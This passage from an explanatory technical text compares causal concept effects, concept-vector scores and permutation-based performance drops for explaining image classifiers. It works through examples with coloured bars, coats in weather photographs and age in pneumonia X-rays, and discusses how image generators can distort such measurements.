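Goyal and colleagues measure effect by changing the picture. They draw a graph in which arrows run from concepts, such as objects and lighting, to the image, and from the image to the classifier's output. A dashed line between two concepts shows that they may have a common cause, as when a busy street brings both cars and bicycles. A concept can reach the output only through the image. The last step is a known computation, since anyone who has the classifier can run it. The earlier step is a generative process,

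I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε),

where ε covers everything the concepts leave open. This g can be real life plus a camera, a program that pastes a car into a photograph, or an image generator.

The Causal Concept Effect of concept C₀ is

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

The causal measure differs from the measure of association only in the "do" operation, which means setting the concept in every picture while leaving the other concepts unchanged. For the bicycle classifier, the analyst would add a car to every photograph, then remove every car, and compare the two average scores. The definition does not work if the concept cannot be changed alone, for example because its presence rules out another concept.

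To compare the measures, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each picture showed one red or green bar. The researchers could compute the causal effect of colour exactly by repainting each test bar in the other colour without changing its position or width. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still gave the same answers after repainting, so the causal effect was zero, but the concept-vector score described earlier was 1.0, its maximum.

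A likely explanation is that the example pictures skewed the concept vector. If most green bars in them are vertical, the boundary between "green" and "red" activations will tilt towards the boundary between "vertical" and "horizontal". Moving activations towards "green" then also moves them towards "vertical".

With stronger correlations, some networks did use colour.

| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | Causal effect | Difference in average scores | Concept-vector score |
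|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The concept-vector score was therefore 1.0 both for a network that ignored colour and for one that relied on it heavily. In their 2022 review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar say the score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction. The result with the bars suggests that even this claim is too strong if "related" means that the concept affects the prediction.

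The same pattern appeared in photographs. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers and trained networks to tell the two apart. When 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers contained the object, its causal effect was 0.13, but the concept-vector score was 0.72. They chose two scenes that are easy to confuse because networks trained on more distinct scenes did not use the object.

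None of these effects is on the attribute that the classifier predicts. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the prediction from the true attribute, because the pixels cause the prediction but rarely cause the attribute. Editing a chest X-ray to make the patient look older may change the classifier's diagnosis, but it doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. So if changing the apparent age lowers performance, that isn't evidence that age causes the disease.

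### A drop without an average effect

Suppose a classifier always judges correctly whether people in photographs are dressed for the weather. Half of the photographs show snow and half show a sunny beach, and half of the people in each place wear a coat. A coat raises the classifier's score from 0 to 1 in snow and lowers it from 1 to 0 on the beach.

The average effect of a coat is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. But shuffling the coats while keeping the labels leaves half of the photographs with the wrong label, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the average effect would conclude that the classifier ignores coats, even though it does no better than chance when they are shuffled.

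Fisher and colleagues derive the general rule for squared error and the best possible predictor. If a share p of the examples has the concept, shuffling raises the average error by

p(1 − p)(m₁² + v₁ + m₀² + v₀),

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the concept's effect among examples that have it, and m₀ and v₀ are the same quantities among the rest. For coats, both means are 0 and both variances are 1, so the error rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The variances are what keep opposite effects from cancelling. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about medicine: a treatment can matter for predicting an outcome even if its average effect is zero, as long as it helps some patients more than others.

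Bjøru and colleagues use a causal measure that also avoids the cancellation here. The probability of sufficiency is

P(Ŷ_do(C=1) = 1 | Ŷ = 0, C = 0).

If a picture lacks the concept and the classifier rejects it, this is the probability that adding the concept would make the classifier accept it. The only rejected people without coats are those in snow, and adding a coat would get all of them accepted, so the probability is 1.

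### An effect without a drop

The opposite case, in which a concept affects the scores but shuffling it doesn't lower performance, is more worrying for a hospital. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.70 to patients with pneumonia and 0.30 to healthy ones, and adds 0.15 if the X-ray looks like that of someone over 60. The causal effect of age is 0.15. But shuffling age leaves the AUROC at 1, because every pneumonia patient still scores at least 0.70 and every healthy patient at most 0.45.

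If the hospital treats every score above 0.40 as pneumonia, every healthy patient over 60 gets a false alarm and no younger one does. If half of the patients have pneumonia, and 80% of those patients but only 20% of the healthy ones are over 60, accuracy is 90%. Shuffling age makes half of the healthy patients appear to be over 60, so accuracy falls to 75%. In this example, the drop in accuracy reveals a reliance on age that the AUROC doesn't show.

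Even accuracy can miss a classifier's reliance on a concept. If half of the patients in both groups were over 60, accuracy would be 75% both before and after the shuffle, because shuffling would only move the false alarms from some healthy patients to others. In general, shuffling a concept that is unrelated to the label and to everything else in the pictures cannot lower any measure of performance, because the shuffled collection has the same mix of pictures and labels as before. Permutation importance can therefore overlook reliance that has no medical justification.

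The table's entries for the coloured bars are for a hypothetical network that classifies every bar correctly in the version where colour matched the class 90% of the time.

| Concept | Difference in average scores | Average effect | Fall in AUROC after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bar | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Coat | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Age, more common among the ill | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0 |

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately rank concepts by their effect on performance, and contrast this with methods that measure effects on predictions. An analyst can measure both with the same pictures. Shuffling assigns a concept to captions at random, much as a clinical trial assigns a treatment. The analyst can therefore estimate the Causal Concept Effect within the shuffled set by taking the average score of pictures whose captions list the concept and subtracting the average score of the others.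 This difference would be 0.15 for the pneumonia classifier. For coats, it would be 0 overall, but +1 among snow pictures and −1 among beach pictures.

### The change happens in the scene

All of these measurements change what a picture shows and record how the classifier responds. They don't alter anything inside the network. Changing the chairs in a picture can lower performance by the same amount whether the network detects chairs or only the thin vertical lines in their backs.

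The measured size of an effect also depends on the method used to change the image. Goyal and colleagues estimated the causal effect of colour in two ways, both using a variational autoencoder, an earlier type of image generator that turns a picture into a short code and back. The first method generated both colour versions of each bar from the same random code. The second started with a real test picture and generated only the version in the opposite colour. For a network in which colour had a true effect of 0.58, the first method gave an estimate of 0.59 and the second gave 0.30. For another network, with a true effect of 0.39, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.04.

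Both estimates in each pair were for the same classifier. The method that did worse compares real pictures with generated ones, so flaws in the generated picture can affect the measured difference. This may partly explain the poor estimates, and Jabbour and colleagues avoid the problem by generating their baseline. An analyst who had only the figure of 0.04 would have concluded that colour hardly mattered.

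People can also disagree about whether changing a concept includes changing what comes with it. For example, fluid around the lungs may come with age. If the fluid is allowed to appear as age increases, the test shows how a classifier's scores would change as patients grow older. Independent permutation leaves the fluid unchanged, so it shows whether the classifier responds to age itself.

Some recent editors deliberately let related concepts change. The system in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a vision-language model a list of the concepts in a picture and how they influence one another. The model predicts what else would change, and the editor makes those changes too while preserving the rest. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on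 and off while respecting correlations between features. Pictures from such editors may look more natural, but a shuffle that used them would attribute the effects of everything that changed to the edited concept alone.

The average effect also depends on the collection of photographs. If 80% of the weather photographs showed snow, the average effect of a coat would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 0, with no change to the classifier. A drop in performance also depends on the labels, which aren't used to calculate the average effect.

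### What an analyst may conclude

When all three assumptions hold, a clear drop supports the claim that the classifier's performance on this collection depends on the concept, as the generator draws it, by about the size of the drop. This causal claim is stronger than any that a test of association can support. The absence of a drop supports only the claim that performance on this collection doesn't depend on the concept. The concept may still influence the classifier's scores, and the analyst has to examine them to rule that out.

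The drops are not shares of a total. In the weather example, shuffling snow lowers the AUROC by 0.5, just as shuffling coats does, although the classifier has only 0.5 to lose before it is guessing. A large drop also doesn't mean that the list of concepts is complete. Yeh and colleagues describe a separate measure for that, the completeness score:

(A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess).

Here A_model is the classifier's accuracy, A_guess is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores alone. If the list included snow but not coats, A_concepts would be 50% and the completeness score would be 0, even though snow has the largest possible drop. Calculating the completeness score requires the network's activations, so outsiders cannot do it for a proprietary classifier.

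If the concept isn't permutable, because the rest of the caption contradicts its new value, a small drop in performance means little unless the concept classifier confirms that the pictures changed. A large drop is more informative, but the analyst first has to check that the contradiction didn't distort the pictures.

If effective generation fails, the drops measure only the classifier's behaviour on generated pictures. A large drop can still show that the classifier can respond to the concept, which may be reason enough to collect real photographs and investigate further. It doesn't show how much the classifier relies on the concept in photographs, where other cues may be available. A drop of zero is uninformative if the generator draws the concept badly.

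Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for detecting a faulty generator. One treats the class label as the concept. When they changed the digit in pictures of coloured digits, the classifier's ten probabilities moved by 0.152 on average, close to the maximum of 0.2. The other adds a dummy concept, set by coin flip, that the classifier should ignore. Its measured effect was 0.003. They caution that an estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong, but that failing them suggests it is badly wrong.

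A concept assigned by coin flip would be a poor check on drops in performance, because shuffling it cannot lower performance whatever the classifier does. A better choice is a concept that is correlated with the label but that the classifier is known to ignore, such as televisions for the home classifier that relied on people.

If a concept is not permuted independently of the others, a drop in performance shows that the classifier relies on something that changed with the concept, which may or may not be the concept itself. The drop can also be too large or too small, so it doesn't set a reliable upper or lower limit on the concept's importance. For example, the generator that drew couches only alongside televisions made televisions look too important and couches not important enough.

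The analyst can still make a broader claim by treating the tangled concepts as one, as Fisher and colleagues mention for correlated columns in a table. With the faulty generator, shuffling couches and televisions together would lower the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.50. The analyst could then report that the classifier relies on couches, televisions or both, but would need a better generator to find out which.
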